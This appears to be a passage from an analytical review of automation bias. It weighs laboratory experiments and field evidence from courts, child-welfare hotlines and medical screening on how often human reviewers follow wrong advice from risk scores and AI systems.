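This measure combines agreement with correct and wrong advice, but the paper's other figures make it possible to separate them. Participants' decisions were correct 59.4% of the time without the charts and 59.8% with them. Because the AI was right in half the cases,

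agreement when the AI is wrong = overall agreement − overall accuracy + 50 points

agreement when the AI is right = overall agreement + overall accuracy − 50 points

Participants followed about 49% of the wrong recommendations and 68% of the correct ones without the charts, and about 47% and 66% with them. If the charts had any effect, they slightly reduced reliance on all advice. They could hardly have done more, since a chart about the AI's general bias contains no information about whether a particular candidate will reoffend.

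The charts also made the system harder to use. Its average score on a standard usability questionnaire was 72.8 out of 100 without them and 65.2 with them.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the accuracy gaps they rely on provide little evidence of a change in racial bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 26.6 points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with the AI, and 11.1 with the charts. These gaps were based on 8, 16 and 32 decisions respectively, and gaps based on fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance. The researchers report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant problem with the unequal numbers. However, a person with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time would show average gaps of roughly 27, 19 and 14 points after that many decisions, which is close to what the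 study observed.

### Accountability and practice with errors

Accountability gives people a reason to check the machine, whereas warnings and explanations give them more information about it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in 2000 in a follow-up to their cockpit experiment. Students showed less automation bias when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

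Requiring people to justify their decisions only when they override the machine gives them a reason to agree with it. Holding them accountable for accuracy is likely to help only where they can check the advice. The students in the cockpit experiment could check it against their gauges, but someone given a five-line profile of a defendant has nothing further to check.

Accountability may also counteract the "moral buffer" effect described in earlier research that Green and Chen cite, in which automated systems made people feel less responsible for their actions. However, people who are held accountable also spend time and attention checking correct advice, and most of a good system's advice is correct.

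Another way to encourage checking is to let people experience the machine's failures during training. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants supervised a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. This is direct evidence that the experience reduced complacency, but a sample of 24 is too small to estimate how many commission errors the extra checking prevents. The result is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, since training could reduce the bias without eliminating it.

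Practice can worsen people's decisions if it exposes them to errors they could not have recognised. In another of Green and Chen's conditions, participants learned after each prediction what the defendant or borrower had done. The researchers regarded this feedback as training, but it made predictions worse. Predictions about defendants had an average accuracy of 0.751 with feedback, about the same as without the tool, compared with 0.774 for people who saw the score but got no feedback.

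Participants' estimates got worse after the first case. Their estimate for the first defendant matched the tool's 42.9% of the time, but their later estimates matched it only 26.4% of the time on average. Many participants switched to estimates of 0% or 100%, apparently because the feedback told them only whether a person had caused trouble. If a defendant has a 30% risk, an estimate of 0% will look perfect seven times out of ten, but it scores 0.70 on average on the experiment's scale, while an estimate of 30% scores 0.79.

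Trainees therefore need to see errors that they could have caught, together with the evidence that would have exposed them. For example, an agency could show them a risk score calculated from the wrong criminal record. Showing them a list of low-risk defendants who later reoffended might only teach them to distrust sound estimates.

### Less reliance or better discrimination

A measure can reduce how often people follow wrong advice either by making them follow less advice of every kind or by helping them tell good advice from bad. The table shows how often people followed wrong and correct advice without and with three of the measures. The last row comes from Shaw and Nave's experiment with payment and feedback. The figures for correct advice in the first row and all the figures in the second are calculated from published averages.

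| Measure | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice followed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing functions, food task | 64% → 48% | 72% → 67% | 8 → 19 |
| Fairness charts, parole task | 49% → 47% | 68% → 66% | 19 → 19 |
| Payment and feedback, puzzles | 80% → 58% | 88% → 92% | 8 → 34 |

The fairness charts did not change the gap between how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice, so they did not help people tell the two apart. The graphical warnings that Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested were worse, because people rejected more of the better advice. Forcing functions did help people tell correct advice from wrong advice, but they also somewhat reduced the use of correct advice. Payment and feedback did not have this drawback, but they seem to have worked largely by getting people to solve more puzzles themselves.

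Even a measure that helps people tell right advice from wrong can lower their overall accuracy if the AI is rarely wrong. In the food task, forcing functions raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, so the two effects would cancel out if the AI were wrong in about 21% of cases. If the effects stayed the same at other error rates, accuracy would rise by 3 points with an AI that was wrong in a third of cases and fall by almost 4 with one that was wrong in 5%.

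An agency might still choose a forcing function for the more reliable system if the errors the function prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes. With a system error rate of 5%, the prevented errors would have to be about five times as serious on average.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially, and considering the AI's uncertainty when choosing those cases. This would spare people the extra effort in most cases where the AI is right, but it would offer little protection against errors the AI makes with high confidence.

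## Evidence from courts and agencies that use such systems

An agency has to know how often its system is wrong, and what its staff do when it is, to decide whether a forcing function is worth using. Researchers who study working courts and agencies usually know neither, unlike those who plant errors, so they rely on randomised trials, technical faults and old case records.

### The Dane County trial

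In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides soon after an arrest how the arrested person can go free until the case is over. The officer either accepts a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or sets cash bail, which the person has to deposit first. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers ran a trial there of the Public Safety Assessment, which the judges in Yacoby's study also used. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomised trial of a risk tool's effect on real court decisions.

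The tool scores a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violent crime. The county's version then recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The officer received a printout only if the number was even. It showed the scores, the recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history. The officer always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or record.

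*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. It describes the same judge deciding with and without the tool, but the trial's final report refers to "Commissioners" in the plural. If one person made most of these decisions, the results may reflect that person more than judges in general.

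| Tool recommended | Judge chose | Recommendation withheld (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Accounts of the trial often mention that the judge went against about 30% of the recommendations. That figure comes from the cases where the judge never saw the recommendation and so could not have rejected it. Where the judge did see it, the rate was 24.5%. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received recommendations followed 70% of them, but the table implies 75.5%.)

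Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10). This is a small share of all cases, but nearly a fifth of those in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed with the tool. Lay participants in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues moved towards the program's advice by almost exactly the same amount.

The judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the tool's recommendation and 25.6% with it. Some decisions became harsher and others more lenient, and the two shifts cancelled out. This is why Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on decisions even though the judge and the tool agreed more often. A court that monitored only its total use of bail would have missed the tool's influence.

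*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in the full trial, with modest but statistically significant shifts in decisions toward the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the tool was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference came from more people having to pay bail of $500 or less.

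### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out whether these shifts improved decisions, researchers have to count the judge's errors, but they can observe only one kind directly because the decision determines which outcomes they see. This is called the selective labels problem. If the judge accepts a signature bond and the person commits a crime, the error appears in the records. If the judge sets bail that the person can't pay, researchers can't observe how the person would have behaved if released. When people do pay, their behaviour doesn't reliably show how they would have behaved on a signature bond, because having money at stake may have changed it.

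Random assignment lets researchers measure how the tool changes the amount of unnecessary cash bail without knowing how common it is. The groups with and without the tool should contain about the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people when the tool is available, fewer of them face unnecessary cash bail.

Preliminary counts from Imai and colleagues show how this works for new crimes. The table gives shares of all cases in each group.

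| Received a signature bond and | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Committed no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |

Releases that led to a crime fell by 1.1 points. Harmless people received signature bonds 0.7 points more often, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by 0.7 points. In total, the judge's errors fell by just under 2 points. But the margin of error calculated from these counts is about 7 points in either direction, so the tool could have made decisions worse. Using slightly updated data and adjusting for the characteristics of the people arrested, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, whether they counted new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

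They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but an analysis of the raw counts could hardly have detected an effect of realistic size. Agreement with the tool rose by only 5.6 points. If no other decisions changed and every change corrected an error, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points, which is within the 7-point margin. A mix of good and bad changes would have had a smaller effect. The lack of a detectable change is therefore weak evidence that the judge followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones.

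Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the judge had always followed the tool. They know the outcome where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge accepted a signature bond, but not where the judge was harsher than the tool recommended, so they calculated a range of possible error rates. Even with this uncertainty, always following the tool would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%.

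Having a human make the final decision therefore protected people from a tool that was too harsh. But seeing the tool's recommendations did not make the judge detectably better at knowing when to depart from them. The researchers gave the same information about each person to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and its recommendations would also have led to more unnecessary bail.

The final report found no significant change in crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness. About 28% of people committed a new crime when the tool was available, compared with 27% when it was not. Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The first is that the scores predicted behaviour poorly, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only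 about 5% of the people arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

If that estimate is right, crime rates are a poor test for automation bias in this court, because a judge who followed every recommendation without reading the file might have produced almost the same crime figures as a careful one. Some people with a score of 5 had to pay bail because of the tool, with no measurable benefit to anyone else, although Griffin and colleagues conclude that it did no harm.

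### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The Dane County researchers did not know which recommendations were wrong when the judge received them. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created conditions closer to those of a laboratory experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the hotline staff who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect the county should investigate.

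In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to score each call from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that authorities will later remove a child from home or that someone will call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the call for "mandatory" investigation. Staff can decide against investigating only with a supervisor's approval.

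The county later discovered that the software had calculated some scores from incorrect data. Database queries had returned zeros for information that was on record, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones that staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to add or remove the mandatory label. Some differences had causes other than the faulty data, such as new information about which adult was the suspected abuser. The researchers excluded calls on which staff had no choice, which left 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

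The tool changed which kinds of calls staff investigated, although the overall share they investigated was about 45% both before and after its introduction. Among calls whose recalculated scores qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff were less likely to follow the label when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled because of the fault. Staff also seemed to resist scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest.

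The 57% does not measure harm, even though it looks like a rate of following wrong advice. Staff would have investigated many of these calls without the label, and some probably deserved investigation for reasons that the score did not capture.

The figures also don't prove that staff noticed the errors. Staff who ignored the tool and relied only on the call and the family's records would still investigate more of the calls with a high true score, whatever score the screen showed, and that alone could create a difference between correct and wrong labels. The study is therefore good evidence that staff had an independent basis for their decisions, but weaker evidence that they could tell when the tool had failed.

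That independent basis was unusually strong. Staff heard the allegations, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the family in the county records that the tool drew on, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these things probably helped, and ask whether staff who have always worked with a score would do as well.

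The tool also showed its score without an explanation or the data behind it. If it had displayed "no previous referrals" for a family with several, staff might have discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the display and not opened the records.

After the tool's introduction, staff investigated calls that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference to these calls, it is unclear how the tool could have raised the rate from 58% to 71%. Perhaps the largest errors affected families with long histories, because they had the most information for the fault to erase. Staff would then have seen at once from the records that these calls were serious. The rise could also reflect unrelated changes between the periods before and after the tool's introduction, although De-Arteaga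 and colleagues know of none in the county's policies or in the types of calls it received.

Some evidence suggests that staff were right to act on the calls with scores that were too low. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. But nobody knows what investigators would have found in the calls that staff turned away.

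Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied a similar natural experiment in Maryland, where people had miscalculated the recommended sentence on some sentencing worksheets. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that, for violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. People rather than computers made these errors, but the cases show that sitting judges can follow wrong advice even when the correct calculation is available to them. They also show that resistance can depend on the direction of an error, in which case an average over all errors would hide the judges' tendency to follow one kind.

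### Sentencing and bail records

Faults like the one in Allegheny County are rarely made public, so most field research relies on ordinary court records. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify convicted people who could safely receive a punishment other than prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often departed from its advice and that its influence on sentences fell over time. If judges had gradually stopped checking the tool's advice before following it, one would expect its influence to have grown.

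Defendants' age, employment and marital status predicted when judges would be more lenient than the tool advised, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. Some of the judges' departures from the tool's advice may reflect relevant facts that the tool left out, and others may reflect racial bias.

Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that following the tool's advice every time would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. They had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. But judges see things that the score leaves out, and if they imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, the estimate of reoffending is too low.

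Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University and colleagues later studied more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia. They found that low-risk offenders were more likely to avoid jail when the tool recommended an alternative, but that judges offered alternatives less readily to Black offenders. The two Virginia studies are compatible because advice can influence many sentences even if judges often reject it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied whether judges' overrides of a bail algorithm help or harm. They relied on the court's random assignment of cases, which meant that different judges saw similar defendants. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 70%, the extra people whom the lenient judge releases give some idea of how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved. Researchers can't use this method to learn about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains.

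When they overrode the algorithm, some of the 62 judges made better decisions than it did and others made worse ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the two groups reacted to different facts. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. The pattern is only suggestive with so few judges, but it means that a court-wide average can hide both helpful and harmful overrides. Encouraging more overrides would make decisions worse where judges were reacting to the wrong facts.

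### How modest is the influence?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They base this on the null result in Dane County, the frequency of overrides and the declining influence of Virginia's tool.

A meta-analysis they cite suggests a larger effect. Across its 22 observational studies, the use of risk tools was associated with an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. They call this reduction small, but if a court would otherwise have incarcerated 40% of defendants, this odds ratio would lower the share to about 30%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the researchers who combined the studies rated the evidence as weak.

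The review also leaves out Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. This let Albright estimate the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the risk score. A recommendation to be lenient made judges more lenient in borderline cases. McLaughlin and Spiess cite this finding in support of their model.

A recommendation can sway borderline cases and still have a modest average effect, because in most cases the judge is already sure or already agrees with the tool. In Dane County, the influence looks slight when measured as 5.6% of all cases, but considerable as a fifth of all disagreements. The second figure is more relevant to a defendant whose case could go either way.

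Albright's estimate doesn't show over-reliance either, because following a recommendation to be lenient may well be the right decision. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, an earlier paper by Albright, from 2019, found that the racial gap in detention grew after Kentucky introduced its recommendations. It also found that judges in counties with a larger share of white residents followed the recommendations more often, and that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. If the recommendations were sound, some of the harm came from judges who relied on them too little.

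The claim that average effects are modest is therefore fairly well supported, at least for the few American tools that researchers have studied. There is much less evidence on over-reliance. Of the software studies described here, only the one in Allegheny County identified scores that were wrong when staff saw them. In the others, judges might have overridden a quarter of all recommendations and still followed most of the bad ones.

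### What 96.8% agreement can and cannot show

Journalists and critics often use a low override rate as evidence that officials rubber-stamp a system's output. Officials in Catalonia reportedly disagreed with RisCanvi, the prison risk tool that the Deusto experiments imitated, only 3.2% of the time. Whether this is alarming depends on how often RisCanvi is wrong.

Suppose that officials never override a correct assessment, so that all of their disagreements catch real errors. This is the most favourable assumption possible, and it gives a minimum for how often they follow wrong advice:

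lowest possible wrong-advice follow rate = 1 − (override rate / error rate)

The table applies this to 1,000 assessments, of which officials override 32.

| System is right | Wrong assessments | Errors caught, at most | Errors followed, at least | Lowest possible follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 50 | 32 | 18 | 36% |
| 90% of the time | 100 | 32 | 68 | 68% |
| 66% of the time | 340 | 32 | 308 | 91% |

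The same 96.8% agreement could therefore mean that officials catch almost two thirds of the system's errors or fewer than a tenth. If the system were right at least 96.8% of the time, they could be catching every error. But the table gives only the minimum share of errors that officials accept, and the true share could be 100% in every row if they overrode only correct assessments. Agreement is most informative when the system is known to be poor, because officials who rarely disagree with it must be accepting many of its errors.

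Even if officials usually followed RisCanvi's recommendations, that wouldn't show that it had changed their decisions, because they might have decided the same way without it. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched 70% of the recommendations that the judge hadn't seen.

Discussions of RisCanvi often cite its positive predictive value of 18%, which means that of every 100 people the tool rated as high risk, 18 went on to reoffend. This figure leaves out everyone the tool rated as low risk, so it can't be used to work out RisCanvi's overall error rate.

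An invented example shows how much positive predictive value and accuracy can differ. A tool rates 1,000 released prisoners. It puts 100 in the high-risk group, of whom 18 reoffend, and 900 in the low-risk group, of whom 27 reoffend. Its positive predictive value is 18%. But if a high rating counts as a prediction that the person will reoffend, and a low rating as a prediction that they won't, the tool was right about 18 people in the first group and 873 in the second, so its accuracy is 89%. Someone who mistook the 18% for its accuracy would conclude that it was wrong 82% of the time, and that officials who overrode 3.2% of its ratings must have followed at least 96% of its errors.

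Accuracy can also mislead. Only 45 people in the example reoffended, so a tool that rated everyone as low risk would be right 95.5% of the time but useless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against relying on accuracy for this reason. The tool in the example is less accurate but more informative, because people in its high-risk group reoffended six times as often as the others (18% compared with 3%).

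The 82 people in the high-risk group who did not reoffend may have had nothing in their records to set them apart, like many of the mispredicted defendants in the recidivism experiments, so an official should not necessarily have caught these errors. A positive predictive value also depends on whose behaviour researchers can observe. If officials keep the most dangerous prisoners inside because of a high rating, those prisoners cannot reoffend in the community, and the tool looks less accurate than it is when researchers judge it only by the people released.

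## How far the experiments carry over to working human oversight

Nobody knows how often Catalan officials follow RisCanvi when it is wrong. A rate measured in an experiment may not apply to them, because people may follow wrong advice more or less often at work than in a laboratory. Even an accurate rate would not show how much damage the advice does, because that also depends on how often the system is wrong.

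### Follow rate and harm

The share of decisions that go wrong through advice is at most

error rate of the system × wrong-advice follow rate

The table applies this to an invented experiment and an invented office.

| | Experiment | Office |
|---|---|---|
| System is wrong | One third of cases (33%) | 2% of cases |
| People follow its wrong advice | 20% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Decisions that go wrong through advice | 6.7% | 1.6% |

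The participants catch four errors in five and the officials only one in five, so the officials are a much weaker safeguard. Yet advice spoils about four times as many decisions in the experiment as in the officials' work. An agency needs the follow rate, the share of wrong advice that reviewers accept, to judge whether they are doing their job. To decide whether to keep the system, it needs to know how many decisions the advice spoils and how many errors correct advice prevents.

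The product is an upper limit because people would have got some of these cases wrong anyway. If the officials would have misjudged 30% of them without advice, the advice causes errors in 1.1% of decisions, not 1.6%. Correct advice would offset these errors if it prevented an error in just over 1% of the other cases. Even so, an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year could get 1,600 of them wrong by following advice.

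Applying a single laboratory figure to this office gives a very inaccurate estimate. Multiplying the experiment's 20% follow rate by the office's error rate gives 0.4%, a quarter of the true figure. Using the experiment's 6.7% overstates the true figure fourfold.

### Rare errors, long use and real consequences

AI errors are usually much rarer at work than in experiments that plant them. Sánchez points out that the sham AI in the mammography experiment was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. Rarer errors probably raise the follow rate, since someone who found nothing in the last hundred checks has little reason to make the next one thorough. The size of this effect is unclear. The pathologists whose AI was wrong in only 2.3% of observations adopted about a tenth of its errors, so people don't always stop checking a reliable system.

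Planting many errors reduces the number of judgements an experiment needs. Collecting 500 cases of wrong advice takes about 1,500 judgements if the AI is wrong a third of the time, but 25,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

Most experiments also last a single session, while officials may use a system for years. Longer use could raise or lower the follow rate. People may learn where a system is weak, and the influence of Virginia's sentencing tool did fall over time. But they may also lose the skills they need to catch its errors. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics had started using AI to detect adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% in the three months after.

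The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. But if the loss of skill is real, tests run when a system is new will underestimate how easily it can mislead professionals later.

Laboratory participants risk a few cents or nothing. Professional consequences give people more reason to check advice, and payment helped participants reject a chatbot's errors. But liability does not always encourage checking. According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Real stakes probably make people reject more of the errors that would expose them to blame but accept more of the cautious errors. An experiment without stakes could therefore overestimate how often people accept the first kind and underestimate how often they accept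 the second.

Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to record their reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation, which would make agreeing no easier than overriding.

### Files, colleagues and appeals

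Participants in an experiment get a fixed set of facts, while an official can often open another file or ask a question. Officials should therefore follow wrong advice less often if the extra evidence exposes the error, as county records could for child-welfare staff in Allegheny County.

But more information does not always help. Laboratory participants usually see only a few relevant facts, in the same format each time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the objection that this overstates how well unaided people would decide in court, where judges must pick the relevant facts out of police reports, victim statements and other material. Judges may also ignore much of what they have. In a 1975 study, judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment with hypothetical bail cases, a simple rule using two factors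 best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

These judges had no software, yet most of their decisions already followed someone else's advice or a simple rule. The chance to investigate therefore probably reduces how often people follow AI advice by less than the amount of material in the file would suggest. A risk score may partly replace a prosecutor's influence, and an experiment that compares the score with a careful reading of the evidence can't detect this.

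Most participants also decide alone, without the colleagues that officials have. The AI Act makes a second opinion compulsory in one area, identification by certain biometric systems such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, according to the text of Article 14 published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where the law considers it disproportionate.

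If two reviewers judge independently and each accepts 20% of false matches, only 4% get past both. If each accepts 80%, 64% get past both. A second reviewer therefore catches a smaller share of the first one's errors when both accept false matches more often. That share shrinks further if the same features of an image mislead both reviewers, or if the second knows what the first decided.

Appeals can reduce the harm from wrong advice, but they don't change how often officials follow it. They work only if someone knows about the decision and has a reason to challenge it. A detained defendant meets both conditions, but a child whose family the hotline decides not to investigate may have no one to complain for them. Appeals are therefore more likely to correct harsh errors than lenient ones, and a court that learns about its mistakes only from appeals will get a distorted picture of its system's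 errors.

### When the errors are hard to see

Some errors of real systems, like the discriminatory recommendations described earlier, can't be detected from any single case. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independently tested it. Sánchez reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no good way to judge the model's overall performance.

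Another example is a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues examined its scores for 49,618 patients at an American hospital and found that it used past medical spending to measure illness. Because less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation that measured illness directly, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

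Reviewers probably follow such errors more often than participants in experiments follow obvious ones. As with mispredictions, that would not mean that the reviewers were careless.

Real systems can also help much more than a sham AI designed to fail. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or to standard screening, in which two people read each scan. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screenings, which include those that readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women versus 1.76). The AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

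This result is compatible with the eye-tracking experiment in which British readers overlooked more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. The Swedish trial measured how all the AI's output, good and bad, affected cancer detection, while the experiment isolated cases where the AI failed. Swedish radiologists may well have missed some cancers because the AI did not mark them, but they found more cancers overall. Someone who knew only the experiment's result would have predicted that AI makes screening more dangerous.

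Rare and subtle errors probably make people follow wrong AI advice more often at work than in experiments, while extra evidence and independent colleagues make them follow it less often. Nobody has measured all these influences together, so there is no known way to convert the rate at which people follow wrong advice in the laboratory into a rate for a particular workplace.

### How often a judge sees the advice

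Even a trial in a working court can mismeasure a tool's influence. Researchers usually assume that seeing advice in one case doesn't change what a judge does in another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question this assumption. In the Dane County trial, for example, the judge saw the tool's recommendation in only half the cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might largely ignore a score that is often missing, but rely on one that is always there. Raji and Liu describe this with a model that can be written as

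chance of following the tool in a disagreement = b + a × share of earlier cases with a score

Here b is the share of disagreements in which the judge would follow the tool with no exposure to it, and a is how much that share grows when exposure rises from no cases to every case. Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.4, and the tool would detain 10 percentage points more defendants than the judge would alone. If a trial shows the score in half of all cases, the judge follows the tool in 40% of disagreements, and detention rises by 4 points in the cases with a score. If the court then uses the tool in every case, the judge follows it in 60% of disagreements and detention rises by 6 points, so the trial's estimate is a third too low.

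Frequent advice can also have the opposite effect if a judge has limited capacity to respond to warnings. Raji and Liu's model for this is

chance of following the tool in a disagreement = b − a × share of earlier cases with a high-risk warning

Suppose b is 0.5, a is again 0.4, and the tool rates half of all defendants as high risk. In the trial, a quarter of cases come with a warning, so the judge again follows the tool in 40% of disagreements and detention rises by 4 points. If the tool is used in every case, half the cases come with a warning, the judge follows the tool in 30% of disagreements, and detention rises by 3 points. A trial that finds a 4-point effect is therefore compatible with either a larger or a smaller effect in routine use. A third model in the paper covers judges who see the tool make mistakes and lose trust in it.

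Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate how the assignment of scores to judges could change the estimated effect on decisions. In one design, two judges each saw the score in half their cases. In the other, one judge always saw it and one never did. The estimated effect differed between the designs by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but by little for white men. These results depend on how Raji and Liu assumed judges would react, so they are not evidence of how real judges behave. A tenfold change can also be small in percentage points if the original effect was close to zero.

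The Dane County researchers tested whether advice in one case affected decisions in others and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the problem they describe. It rearranges the order in which the judge saw advice but doesn't change the share of cases with advice, which is what matters in their models. A better trial would give some judges the tool in every case and others in none. It would need many judges, because with only two, any difference in their decisions might come from the judges themselves rather than the tool.

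### Why the task matters

Results from one kind of task may not apply to another. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI performed about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The loss appeared in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content, such as writing, showed significantly greater gains.

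Vaccaro and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which a person working with AI must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions*, people who saw a tool's risk scores predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the tool alone. That combination failed the standard, although a court that had previously relied on unaided people would have gained from it.

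The meta-analysis also found that combining people with AI improved performance when people were better than the AI alone, but worsened it when the AI was better. As systems improve, more of them will outperform their reviewers, whose changes will then tend to lower average accuracy. An agency therefore can't justify human oversight by assuming that adding a reviewer improves decisions. Oversight can still be worthwhile if the reviewer prevents a few especially serious errors, or if someone has to take responsibility for the decision.

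An average over such varied tasks is also a poor prediction for any one workplace. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few can have involved language models like today's. Vaccaro and colleagues compared overall performance, which does not isolate how people respond to wrong advice.

### From risk scores to language models

Nearly all the field evidence from courts concerns simple statistical formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the weights in the Public Safety Assessment seem to come from a standard regression model, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. They could identify only one criminal risk tool in use that was built with advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. But judges have begun using language models, which can influence a decision in many more ways than a score can.

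In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the main US federal courts below the Supreme Court, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The listed tools included ChatGPT and legal publishers' AI research assistants.

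Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%. Only five judges (4.5%) said they used AI to inform decisions, and two (1.8%) said they used it to make them. The true shares could be lower, because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, or higher, because those who use it for decisions may be reluctant to admit it.

Even if few judges ask an AI how to decide, using one for legal research can influence their decisions. A judge who reads only the precedents an AI selected may reach a different conclusion from one who searched independently. No one would record this as following a recommendation. Researchers who study risk scores can compare each recommendation with the decision, but a legal summary often contains no recommendation.

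Some of a language model's errors are easy to check. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who finished a memo and then had an AI write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the AI cited were fake, which a clerk can discover by looking them up. Specialised legal tools have access to real cases, which helps them avoid inventing any, but Jaitley and colleagues warn that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to eliminate. Someone has to read the case to catch those. Better tools could therefore reduce the total harm while raising the follow rate for the errors that remain.

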